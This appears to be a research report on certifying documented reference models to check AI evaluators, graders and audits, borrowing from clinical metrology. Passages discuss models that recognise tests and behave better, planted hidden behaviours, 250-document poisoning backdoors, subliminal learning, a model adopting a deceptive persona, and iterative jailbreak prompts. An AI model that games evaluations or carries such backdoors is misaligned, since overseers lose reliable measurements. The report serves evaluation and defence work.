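Grader B marks ordinary models about 5 points higher than grader A does, but it marks the reference model 20 points higher. The difference between these gaps, *D*, is 20 − 5 = 15 points. If *u*<sub>ref</sub> is 0.9 and *u*<sub>ord</sub> is 0.45, the margin on *D* is about 2 points. Perhaps grader B favours long answers and the reference model writes unusually long ones.

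Linsinger and colleagues based their limits on three-eighths of the largest error that proficiency tests tolerate. By the same rule, a regulator that could tolerate an error of 8 points would set the limit at 3 points, and this reference would fail badly.

Suppose an evaluator who has only grader B gives the target 75, when grader A would have given it 70. If the evaluator subtracts the 20 points found on the reference, the target gets 55, which is 15 points too low, while the original score was only 5 points too high. Subtracting the 5 points found on ordinary models would have given the correct score of 70.

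The test can show that the reference is an odd sample without settling which grader is right. Miller also describes correcting for a known non-commutability bias, which here would mean subtracting the extra 15 points from the reference's difference before using it. This works only while the bias is stable, so the certifying body would have to repeat the test whenever somebody updated grader B. Miller says medical laboratories should recheck commutability periodically but currently do not.

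The test often gives no clear answer. Linsinger and colleagues tested three blood-based references for metals, using 42 samples of human blood. Of the 22 combinations of metal, reference and method that they could assess, 5 were commutable, 1 was not and 16 were inconclusive. According to *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)*, an inconclusive reference may still be usable if only a small part of the margin falls outside the limits. With AI models, the body could often narrow the margin at little expense by running the reference more times.

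Getting enough ordinary models would be harder. Linsinger and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 30 ordinary samples. Thirty language models are easy to find, but many are derived from the same few originals, so they would count as fewer than 30 independent samples. JCTLM also recommends ordinary samples with values above and below the reference's. A frontier target may score higher than every model in the set, in which case the set would not show whether graders A and B still differ by 5 points at that level.

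This is probably the most serious weakness of the analogy. A laboratory can expect its patients' blood to be much the same from year to year, but a new frontier model may have abilities and behaviors that no earlier model had. The same reference might therefore pass the test this year and fail it next year.

### How far behind are the documented models?

The strongest fully documented model is probably K2 Horizon 375B, the largest of six models released in September 2026 by the Institute of Foundation Models at an Abu Dhabi university. The next day, *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026) pointed out that the promised training data was still missing. By November, the release included the pretraining data, logs, code and checkpoints from every training stage, according to *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026). That paper's abstract does not mention the fine-tuning data, which an auditor would need to trace the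 origins of a chatbot's behavior.

K2 Horizon 375B scored well below the frontier even at release. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) gives its score as 47 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Two days earlier, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) had reported a score of 66 for Anthropic's new model.

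The gap is much wider for Olmo 3.1, which has a longer public record. LLMBase's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* republishes Artificial Analysis' scores for the model. For comparison, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the firm Vals AI tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

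| Test | Fully documented model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, September 2026 | K2 Horizon 375B: 47 | Claude Fable 5.1: 66 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Olmo 3.1 32B Think: 6.0% | Claude Fable 5: 53% |
| GPQA Diamond | Olmo 3.1 32B Think: 59.1% | Claude Fable 5: 93.2% |

The GPQA scores come from different testers, so that gap is approximate.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index, with more private test questions. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while the best models with downloadable weights scored 32. K2 Horizon's weights were already public, so it presumably scored no higher than 32. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Artificial Analysis' table of open models has no scores on the new version for Olmo 3.1 or Apertus 70B.

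### Why a weak reference misses faults

Evaluators can't check whether their set-up works by using a reference model that fails nearly every task. Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the tests in the new index, has 70 research tasks for an AI agent to do on a computer. GPT-6 Astra passed 63% of them, or about 44. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model, passed 13%, or about nine, and most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested passed fewer than seven.

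If a broken tool made half of the successful attempts fail, GPT-6 Astra's result would fall from 44 tasks to 22, an obvious drop. DeepSeek's would fall from nine to four or five, which could happen by chance. The fault would be very hard to notice with a model that normally passes only two tasks.

Some documented models may be unable to run such tests. LLMBase lists scores of exactly 0% for Olmo 3.1 32B Think on three benchmarks, covering computer tasks, customer service with tools, and long documents. These zeros may mean that the model could not use the test software or fit the material into its memory, rather than that it tried and failed. Either way, it would be useless for checking an evaluator's set-up on those tests.

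### Faults that affect only the target

A reference and a target with similar scores may still respond differently to a fault or a change in procedure. Some of these differences come from fine-tuning. Prelude 9B, for example, has not been fine-tuned, and OpenEuroLLM says the model has no tool use. If an evaluator's software corrupted the messages between a model and its tools, Prelude could still get a normal score while the target got a very low one.

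Long reasoning causes a similar problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis' new index at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest. If a host ignored the setting, as Microsoft's Azure service once did with an open-weight model, the target could lose up to 23 points. A reference model without an effort setting would lose nothing, so the evaluator would miss the fault.

Even two frontier models can differ in how much a test setting changes their scores. In a table compiled by R&D World (2026), access to tools raises the score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on Humanity's Last Exam from 59.0% to 64.5%, a gain of 5.5 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gains 10.8 points, from 41.4% to 52.2%. An evaluator who forgot to switch on the tools for GPT-5.5, and corrected its score by adding Mythos 5's gain, would make up only about half of the difference.

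Refusals have produced an even larger discrepancy. Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable 5 block some questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and an optional feature passes the blocked questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refused questions as failures.

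These two ways of counting refusals give scores that differ by 37.6 points on Fable 5. On a public model that refused none of the questions, the scores would be identical. An evaluator who compared the two methods only on such a model would wrongly conclude that the choice between them didn't matter.

The effect also depends on the test. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that counting fallbacks as failures lowered that model's score from 85.02% to 79.03% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of computer tasks. The score fell from 22.90% to 10.69% on SRE Bench, where the fallback models helped with 195 of 262 tasks, so no single correction for refusals would be right for both tests.

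A capable model may also recognise a test and behave better than it normally would. To use invented figures, suppose an evaluator has two versions of a safety test, one that looks like an exam and one disguised as ordinary office work. A small public model gives harmful answers to 4% of the prompts in both, so the evaluator decides that the disguise is unnecessary. A frontier model that recognises the exam might give harmful answers to 1% of its prompts and 5% of those in the disguised version. Because the small model can't tell the two versions apart, relying on it would lead the evaluator to choose the wrong one.

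### What happens when a method moves to another model?

Several studies in earlier sections tested the same method on more than one model, which gives some direct evidence on whether results carry over. None of them included a closed frontier model for which the correct answer was known, because outsiders rarely know the correct answer for such models.

In the Japanese part of the government institutes' multilingual exercise, the same automated judge caught 41 of the 81 unacceptable responses from one open-weight model and 11 of the 30 from the other. An evaluator using the first model as a reference could have corrected the second model's count in two ways. Doubling it, because the judge caught about half of the first model's unacceptable responses, would have given 22. Adding 40, the number the judge missed on the first model, would have given 51. The human annotators found 30, so both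 corrections would have been wrong.

AuditBench shows that transfer can fail even when the models have the same origin. All 56 of its models came from one version of Llama, so neither size nor pretraining can explain why the best tool worked well on some and barely helped on others. The models differed in how the researchers planted each behaviour and trained the model to hide it. A regulator could therefore choose a reference model as large as the target and still get a misleading success rate, because nobody knows how a real hidden behaviour would have arisen.

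Detectors for leaked test questions have the same problem. Dataset inference was mostly right on Pythia but repeatedly raised false alarms on OLMo 2. The comparison texts, rather than the change of model, may explain the difference, because they were well matched for Pythia but probably not for OLMo 2. An auditor of a closed model would usually lack well-matched texts too, so the OLMo 2 result is probably the better guide to how the method would perform in such an audit.

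Little is known about whether audit methods stay accurate as models grow. In the studies above, the models with known answers had at most about 70 billion parameters. Larger models tend to memorise more, which should make training texts easier to detect. But developers also train them on more data, and in the Hubble experiments, a text left less of a trace in a larger dataset. Because these effects oppose each other, a detector could be either more or less accurate on a large model than on a small one.

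K2 Horizon could help answer this question. Xing reports that four of the six models learned from the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. An auditor could run one detector on all four with the same list of known texts, and any trend would reflect the models rather than the data. It would also be useful to compare two models trained on the same data that have nearly equal ability but different designs. One uses all its 32 billion parameters for every token, while the other uses about a seventh as many. If a detector's accuracy differed greatly between them, its results would depend on a model's design as well as its ability.

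### Several references instead of one

An obvious remedy is to use several references that cover a range of ability. Suppose grader B scores three references at 22, 44 and 66, and grader A scores them at 20, 40 and 60. Grader B's scores are too high by 10% rather than by a fixed number of points. If grader B gives the target 88, the best estimate is 88/1.1 = 80. An evaluator with only the strongest reference might have subtracted 6 points and reported 82.

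The estimate for the target still assumes that the pattern continues beyond the strongest reference. An evaluator can test this assumption by predicting that reference's result from the two weaker ones. Here, the prediction would be correct. If it were off by 10 points, extending the pattern to a stronger target would be unjustified.

A range of reference models also makes it more likely that at least one will get a middling score on any given test, and faults are easiest to see at middling scores. But the references need to differ in more than size. The K2 Horizon models come from one developer and may behave in similar ways, so an evaluator would learn more by adding Olmo and Apertus than by adding another K2 Horizon model. Even a varied set would not reveal the problem with Fable 5's refusals if none of the models in it had similar safeguards.

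The best reference for checking a grader may draw on many models rather than one. *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* compared several materials for checking tests for a protein that signals heart damage. Pools of leftover patient serum were commutable for every test, while the processed materials from an existing quality programme were commutable for none, with biases ranging from −83% to 944%. The AI equivalent of pooled serum would be a file of saved responses from many ordinary models, with human grades. It could include responses from closed frontier models, which would make it more like the material the grader will have to mark.

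### Stronger models with fewer records

A standards body could use the strongest open-weight model for jobs that don't need training records. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. It also puts the best open model only three points behind the leader on the version of Artificial Analysis' index in use in September.

On the new version of the index, the gap between the leader and the best open model grew to 12 points, and that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did not yet have public weights. The best model that people could download was 26 points behind the leader. The frontier had moved between the two comparisons, but the choice of tests clearly mattered too. For instance, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. A standards body should therefore choose a reference by its score on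 the relevant test, not by its overall rank.

This remedy does not help with audits of training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that a widely used definition of open source requires. Researchers could still plant behaviours in a strong open-weight model, since they would know what they had planted. They could also fine-tune it on a known set of books to test a detector. But a book added during fine-tuning may leave a stronger trace than one from early in pretraining, so the detector might look better than it was.

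### References inside the laboratories

The closest match to a frontier model is another frontier model from the same company. A company could freeze an earlier version, keep its full training record, and let evaluators test it on the company's machines. Its tools, reasoning and refusals would be similar to those of the model being evaluated, and it might be as good at recognising tests. Anthropic did part of this when it had four teams audit a model it had trained to have a hidden objective.

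However, outsiders would have to trust the company's answer key. A mistake like Pythia's labelling error might go unnoticed for years in a private record. A company could also choose a version on which its preferred audit method works well. The different gains from tools suggest that one company's model may be a poor reference for another's.

Public and private references would be more useful together. An evaluator could measure the same fault or error rate on both and check whether the public result predicted the private one. If a detector missed 30% of known texts on K2 Horizon and 32% on the company's frozen model, other auditors would have some reason to rely on the public figure, but they would know not to if it missed 70% on the company's model. Each comparison would be a small commutability test on a model much closer to the target than any public model.

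### Claiming less

The safest approach is to treat a result on a reference model as a claim about that model only. "This evaluator got the certified score on Reference Model A" doesn't depend on the result carrying over to other models. A matching score still rules out many ordinary mistakes, such as a parser that rejects correct answers in the reference's format, but it can't rule out a fault that affects only longer responses, tool calls or refusals.

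An audit method's failure on the reference model counts strongly against it only if there is some reason to think that the target model would be at least as hard. This is often a reasonable assumption, since a method that can't find a known fact in a small, well-documented model is unlikely to succeed on a larger one. But the reference is sometimes the harder case, as Apertus is for detectors that rely on recited training data.

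A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, but it is more useful when the reference models are more varied. An auditor might report that a detector caught between 40% and 75% of known training texts on five documented models from three developers, and that nobody has tested it on a model as capable as the target. A regulator could cite the detector's flags when asking the company for its training records, but would find it much harder to justify a fine with those flags alone.

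## How could a reference model be gamed or misread?

Even a stable, well-documented reference that resembles the target can mislead if people use it badly. An evaluator may adjust its procedure until the reference's score comes out right, without fixing whatever was wrong. A developer may push for a reference that makes its product look good, and readers may take a comparison with the reference as proof of safety. For tests of dangerous abilities, a public model that could serve as the reference might itself be dangerous.

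### Tuning to the published value

Suppose a reference model's certified score is 62.0%, and an evaluator gets 59.0% because its grading program rejects some correct answers. The evaluator tries other settings until one raises the score by three points, without looking for the fault. The gain from the new setting now offsets the grading error on the reference model. A target model that gains nothing from that setting still gets a score that is too low, but the evaluator can point to a reference score that matches the certified one.

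The more settings an evaluator tries, the more likely it is that a faulty set-up will pass. If a faulty set-up has a one-in-four chance of scoring close enough to pass, ten independent attempts give a 94% chance that at least one will.

Changing a procedure after a bad reading can be legitimate. Singapore's institute changed its GSM8K test in the 2024 pilot, but only after the institutes had read the responses and found specific mistakes. A regulator could require evaluators to name the fault behind each change and log every run on the reference, including failures. It could then check the evaluators on a second reference they had not used for tuning.

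Repairing an evaluation can introduce a new fault. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, altered the questions in safety benchmarks to see whether scores changed only when they should. On two benchmarks, one type of alteration never reached the scoring program. Their repair introduced another bug, because the new scorer used only the model's most probable tokens. If the possible answers were not among them, the measured effect was exactly zero. They noticed this only because they inspected the underlying probabilities. Their reported figures would not have revealed either fault.

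### Blind samples

To prevent laboratories from giving test samples special treatment, testers can hide the samples' values or the test itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency's pilot study *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) distinguishes single-blind tests, in which the laboratory knows which samples are tests but not how much lead they contain, from double-blind tests, in which it doesn't know it is being tested.

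In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (2001), Parsons, Reilly and colleagues sent laboratories the same blood samples twice, once openly and once disguised as patients' specimens. The laboratories got unacceptable results on 4.5% of the open samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones. In the first phase, seven of 22 laboratories passed the open test but would have failed on the disguised samples. Parsons and colleagues considered most of the differences too small to matter to patients, but suggested that occasional blind tests might discourage special treatment of test samples.

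In the EPA pilot, customers slipped dust and paint samples into their ordinary shipments to laboratories that had all passed an announced test of samples from the same batches. This time, 29 results (about 11%) fell outside the limits, and those for each type of sample came from only three or four laboratories. Some of the most extreme values were reporting mistakes. EPA analyzed the results with and without the extreme values, because customers would have acted on whatever figures they received.

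One reason for the gap is that a laboratory may measure a known test sample several times and report the average, but measure a customer's sample only once. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* calls this "the averaging problem". An AI evaluator could do the same by averaging ten runs of the reference model and running the target model once.

Blinding a public model is harder than blinding a blood sample. A standards body could withhold the assigned value until the evaluator reports its result, as NIST does with its steel bars, but anyone can download the model and work out the likely value beforehand. The body would therefore need an unpublished version, perhaps one fine-tuned just enough to change the score. For a double-blind test, a cooperating customer could submit this version under an invented product name.

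That would work best in a market with many routine evaluations. Only a few companies make frontier models, so an unfamiliar model from an unfamiliar customer would look suspicious. Customers also need a reason to help, and EPA had to reimburse them for the analyses.

Blind checks on graders would be easier. The body could take saved responses from the reference that several people had already labelled, and mix them with the target's responses before sending them to a grader. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe a similar practice at the Houston Forensic Science Center. Staff there studied how real evidence arrives so that they could make invented cases look genuine, and they add these cases to the ordinary work of sections such as firearms and toxicology.

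### Training on the reference's answers

If an organization publishes a reference model's responses together with their grades, a developer can train another model to write responses that the grader scores highly, and its score may rise even if it is no safer. MLCommons keeps the details of AILuminate's judging system secret for a related reason. A developer with a copy could use it to block every chatbot response it would mark as a violation. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the chatbot could then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

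Published transcripts can also affect a model when nobody intends to cheat. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's experiments. Anthropic said in its 2025 report on the model, quoted by Willison, that this was probably because the model had trained on the experiment's public transcripts. Anthropic then trained the model on prompts from the experiment, paired with responses based on how an older model, not influenced by the transcripts, behaved. This largely, but not completely, removed the behaviour.

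A model with a planted behaviour could cause the same trouble. Later models trained on its transcripts would be exposed to both the hidden behaviour and the questions auditors ask to find it.

According to another passage Willison quotes, Anthropic planned to add "canary strings" to its published transcripts, which are distinctive strings of characters that let developers find the files and leave them out of training. They help only if the developer wants to exclude the files, and a dishonest developer could use them to find the files and train on them. MLCommons forbids developers to tune a system to refuse the benchmark's topics selectively, and even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. It checks compliance through technical measures and developers' own declarations, so a careful cheat might still escape detection.

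### Choosing a flattering reference

The choice of reference can change every grade even if the products stay the same. MLCommons included an early OLMo as a control in AILuminate's first results. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it did so partly because the model was older and less optimised for safety, so its result would show how difficult the test was. OLMo got "Poor", which means it had at least three times as many violations as the reference.

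If MLCommons had used OLMo as the reference, every system in the English results would have earned "Good" or better, including OLMo itself. A system with 1.5 times as many violations as the actual reference would have earned "Very Good" instead of "Fair".

AILuminate's written rule, which selects the best-scoring small open models, leaves little room for this kind of lobbying. Developers could still lobby to change the rule, for example by lowering its size limit of 15 billion parameters, which would probably produce a weaker reference.

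Evaluators may also prefer an easy reference. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses a company that sells tests to forensic examiners. Its president acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier, and examiners usually make errors on 1% or less of its firearms questions. In a 2023 test, however, 19.2% of their answers on the three harder comparisons wrongly matched a bullet to a gun. 98% answered correctly on a fourth bullet, which came from an obviously different type of gun.

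The company does not claim that its tests measure error rates for the whole profession, but Scurich and Albright report that people cite the low rates in court anyway. An AI evaluator could likewise advertise a perfect record on a reference that almost any set-up would score correctly. Before certifying a reference, the body could introduce common faults into an evaluation set-up, such as a broken parser or a short length limit, and publish how many the reference exposed.

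Evaluators have a similar incentive to overrate the products they test. *Peer-review Blinded Assay Test (P-BAT)* describes cannabis laboratories under constant pressure from customers to pass unsafe products or overstate their potency. A laboratory that refuses may lose the customer. A certificate showing that a laboratory measured a reference correctly would not prevent it from testing a customer's product dishonestly.

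### "As safe as the reference"

A comparison with a reference can already reduce a company's obligations in Europe. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must normally have independent evaluators test their models. According to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can claim an exemption by comparing benchmark results and other characteristics, such as the models' design, to show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. A "similarly safe or safer" model may also be exempt from publishing summaries of safety documents, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

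Companies usually have enough information to make this comparison only for their own models. A fully documented public model would make the comparison easier for other companies too, but this is risky if the comparison covers too little.

AILuminate's ordinary prompts do not test a model against a skilled attacker. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval repeatedly adjusted prompts to get past a model's safeguards. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps, and techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on others. A product could therefore match the reference on ordinary prompts and still be much easier to attack.

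A reference model may also look safe because it is incompetent. When MLCommons tried out tests combining images with text, some open models gave harmless answers only because they misinterpreted the request. If such a model were the reference, a more capable product with the same score might still give harmful answers to requests that the reference misinterpreted.

Repeated comparisons could gradually lower the standard. If a regulator let each new model be 10% worse than the last approved one, the fifth would be about 61% worse than the original. To prevent this, the regulator could require companies to compare each new model with one that had itself gone through a full evaluation. Any public statement should include both the violation rates and the kinds of attack the evaluator tried.

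### A complete record of a poisoned model

A fully documented model can still have a hidden fault. Someone may have put harmful documents on the internet before the developer collected the training data, and the developer would then unknowingly publish them with the rest of the data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more ordinary text. Each poisoned document began with a passage of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

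The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size tested. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be much harder for large models.

A reviewer who read only a sample of the published data would almost certainly miss a small poisoning attack. If someone hid 250 poisoned documents among the 3.2 billion that Ai2's search tool covers, and the reviewer read 10,000 at random, they would have less than a 0.1% chance of seeing one.

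The result is limited because gibberish is a nuisance rather than a serious danger, and because the largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, far fewer than recent models use. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, they resumed training from a published Pythia checkpoint and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor.

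If a supposedly clean reference model had a backdoor, its certified benchmark score would still be valid as long as the test did not contain the trigger. But an auditor who found the backdoor might have that correct finding marked as a false alarm.

Published data helps once somebody suspects a particular trigger, because anyone can then search for it. Other influences are harder to search for. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text is unrelated to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference for dolphins passed through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and almost as strongly when the text contradicted that preference. The paper concludes that filtering out trait-related text is not enough to prevent this.

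Tracing tools may not solve this either. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning? Not Reliably* (2026) concludes that this kind of tracing is not a reliable filter. A reviewer also can't necessarily clear a suspicious batch of fine-tuning data by training a model on it alone. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples that had little or no effect by themselves planted a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. The contrast presumably helped the model connect the behaviour with the trigger.

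These findings are a reason to keep better records. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it, so a reference's training record should name the source of any synthetic text. Checkpoints could also help, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that comparing a model's internal activity before and after such training can bring out the implanted behaviour. An auditor can make that comparison only if the developer saved both versions.

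### References for dangerous abilities

Some evaluations test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A reference model without that ability would be useless for checking the evaluator's set-up, because it would fail whether or not the set-up worked. Publicly releasing a model that has the ability would solve this problem, but anyone could then use it to do harm, and nobody could recall the copies.

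Researchers have partly avoided the conflict by using harmless knowledge related to the danger. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as Pythia, each on 550 billion tokens. They left the data unfiltered for one model and, for another, removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of the documents. They then compared the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to such threats.

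O'Brien and colleagues first had to repair the test, because always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that presented each option to the model separately and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. On this version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, with no apparent loss of general ability.

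O'Brien and colleagues released the models, including some with an extra safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects without removing the knowledge. Evaluators could use the models to check whether a test can tell missing knowledge from hidden knowledge:

| Model | Biology knowledge | What a sound test should find |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Present | A score above chance |
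| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | Present but suppressed | A low score that rises after ordinary fine-tuning |
| Filtered | Largely absent | A low score that stays low after ordinary fine-tuning |

The last two rows reflect the experimental results. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to threats.

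However, these references can check only a test of factual knowledge. WMDP-Bio does not measure whether a model can plan an experiment or guide a beginner through one, and the models are far too weak for tests that do. The filtered models also answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, so a test that included a search tool might barely distinguish them from the unfiltered model.

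To check a test of more advanced dangerous abilities, a government institute could keep a capable reference model on its own machines and have evaluators run their procedures there. This would be more cautious than relying on existing capable open models, which developers rarely evaluate with open release in mind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed standards for evaluating such models, and most met none.

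### What can stay secret?

Secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also makes mistakes such as Pythia's labelling error harder to find. How much secrecy is acceptable depends on what the reference model is used for.

Secrecy is least of a problem when a reference model is used to check evaluators, because this use does not require a training record and the check is more convincing when the correct value is hidden. The certifying body could have several laboratories measure the value independently, then publish a single hash of a file containing both the weights and the value. When it retired the reference, it could release the file, unless the model was dangerous. Anyone could then compare the file with the hash to check that the body had not changed the answer after seeing the results.

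A model that anchors a scale should normally be public, so that a developer who gets a bad grade can examine the model its product was compared with. The test questions can stay hidden, as AILuminate's official prompts do, provided developers have similar questions for practice. A scale for dangerous abilities may need a restricted anchor model. If so, at least one institution independent of the certifying body should be able to rerun that model.

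Audits of training data need a public record of that data, because an answer key that nobody can check may be wrong. The body could still plant extra texts and keep the list of them secret until auditors had submitted their results. Researchers who plant a hidden behaviour also need to keep it secret during the audit, but they should afterwards publish the evidence that the model had it. Publication would spoil the model as a test for human auditors, and eventually for AI investigators, once new versions of them had trained on the answer.

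## Who could certify a reference model, and how would regulators use it?

No institution seems ready to certify and maintain a reference model. Metrology institutes know how to assign values, but the UK's institute doesn't consider running large AI systems part of its job, and the US centre that evaluates frontier models is small and has no permanent leader. In Europe, a regulator could probably use a reference model under existing law, but nothing requires one.

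### Four jobs and their standards

Four kinds of organisation share the work on ordinary reference materials. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a standard for each kind, three of them jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

| Role | Standard | Ordinary job | Possible candidate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference material producer | ISO 17034 | Assigns the value and issues the certificate | A metrology institute, using a developer's public model |
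| Testing or calibration laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measures customers' samples or instruments | A government AI institute or a private evaluator |
| Proficiency testing provider | ISO/IEC 17043 | Sends laboratories the same sample and scores their results | The international network of government institutes |
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Inspects the other three and confirms their competence | An existing national accreditor |

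A hospital laboratory, for example, checks its cholesterol test on serum from an outside producer. A proficiency testing provider sends the laboratory samples a few times a year without revealing their cholesterol values, and an accreditor inspects its records and methods. If the laboratory made its own serum and scored its own results, nobody would notice a mistake in the serum.

Under ISO 17034, a producer may pay others to make or measure the material, but it must plan the production, assign the values and authorise the certificate itself. A metrology institute could therefore rent computers and have experienced evaluators run the model, as long as the institute itself assigned the certified score.

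Beauchamp and colleagues describe a class of reference materials that NIST makes with industrial partners, who then use them to serve their own customers. Similarly, an AI developer such as Ai2 could supply a model's weights and training record, and NIST could certify the model's score. The US government has also begun to accept AI tests from companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks that Scale AI published for use by government agencies.

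The government institutes that ran the 2024 joint test are the closest thing AI has to a proficiency testing scheme. To become one, they would need an organiser that assigned a value in advance and did not take part in its own test. Accreditation may be the easiest role to fill, because NIST's laboratory accreditation programme already covers laboratories that test voting machines and cryptographic software, and AI evaluation would extend that work.

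### What the measurement institutes offer

In *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) offers standard datasets, methods for estimating uncertainty and an on-demand testing service, starting with medicine and manufacturing. But NPL thinks metrology institutes would be unwise to compete with Big Tech or to concentrate on deploying and maintaining large algorithms, because this would take an unrealistic amount of money and time. It expects regulators or specialist organisations to handle ongoing conformity assessment, which means repeatedly checking that a product meets the rules.

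NPL does not discuss reference models. Certifying a score for an existing public model would fit what NPL offers, since it would not have to train the model or serve it to the public. But someone would also have to keep the model running as software and processors change, which is closer to what NPL rules out.

The burden of keeping a reference model running depends on its size. At 32 bits per number, the weights of Olmo 3.1 32B take up 128 gigabytes, which fits on two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The weights of K2 Horizon 375B take up 1.5 terabytes and would need at least 19 of these processors. A metrology institute could plausibly keep Olmo running for years, but would probably want a partner for K2 Horizon.

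On paper, the United States has the best arrangement, because NIST certifies reference materials and also houses the centre that evaluates frontier models, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

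It still works on methods. In late November it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves what people can do (announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Separately, NIST runs an online Metrology Center that lists ways of measuring AI. Anyone can propose an entry in about half an hour, and a listing does not mean NIST has endorsed or validated the method. A certificate would be a much bigger commitment, because NIST would be vouching for a particular number.

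The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), also has both kinds of expertise. It has produced certified reference materials at its site in Geel, Belgium, for decades, and it advises the Commission on AI. A 2025 paper by its researchers, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 studies of problems with AI tests. The JRC does not appear to have proposed a certified model, but to produce one it would need to combine existing skills rather than build new ones.

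### What the EU AI Act allows

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be suitably accurate and robust. Under Article 15(2), the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods "as appropriate", in cooperation with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. A reference model could be part of such a method, but the Commission only has to encourage this work, and Article 15(2) places no duty on companies. Many high-risk systems are not language models either, and a public chatbot would be no use for checking a test of software that reads X-rays.

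There is also less urgency than before. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028.

Article 92 matters more for frontier models. It lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the law. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code.

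Article 92 does not prescribe a test method, so the experts could run a reference model first, but they are not required to. Because the power of access covers only the model under investigation, the Commission probably could not use it to make a company run somebody else's model on the company's machines. The experts would have to run the reference model on their own machines, which would check their prompts and grading but not the company's hosting.

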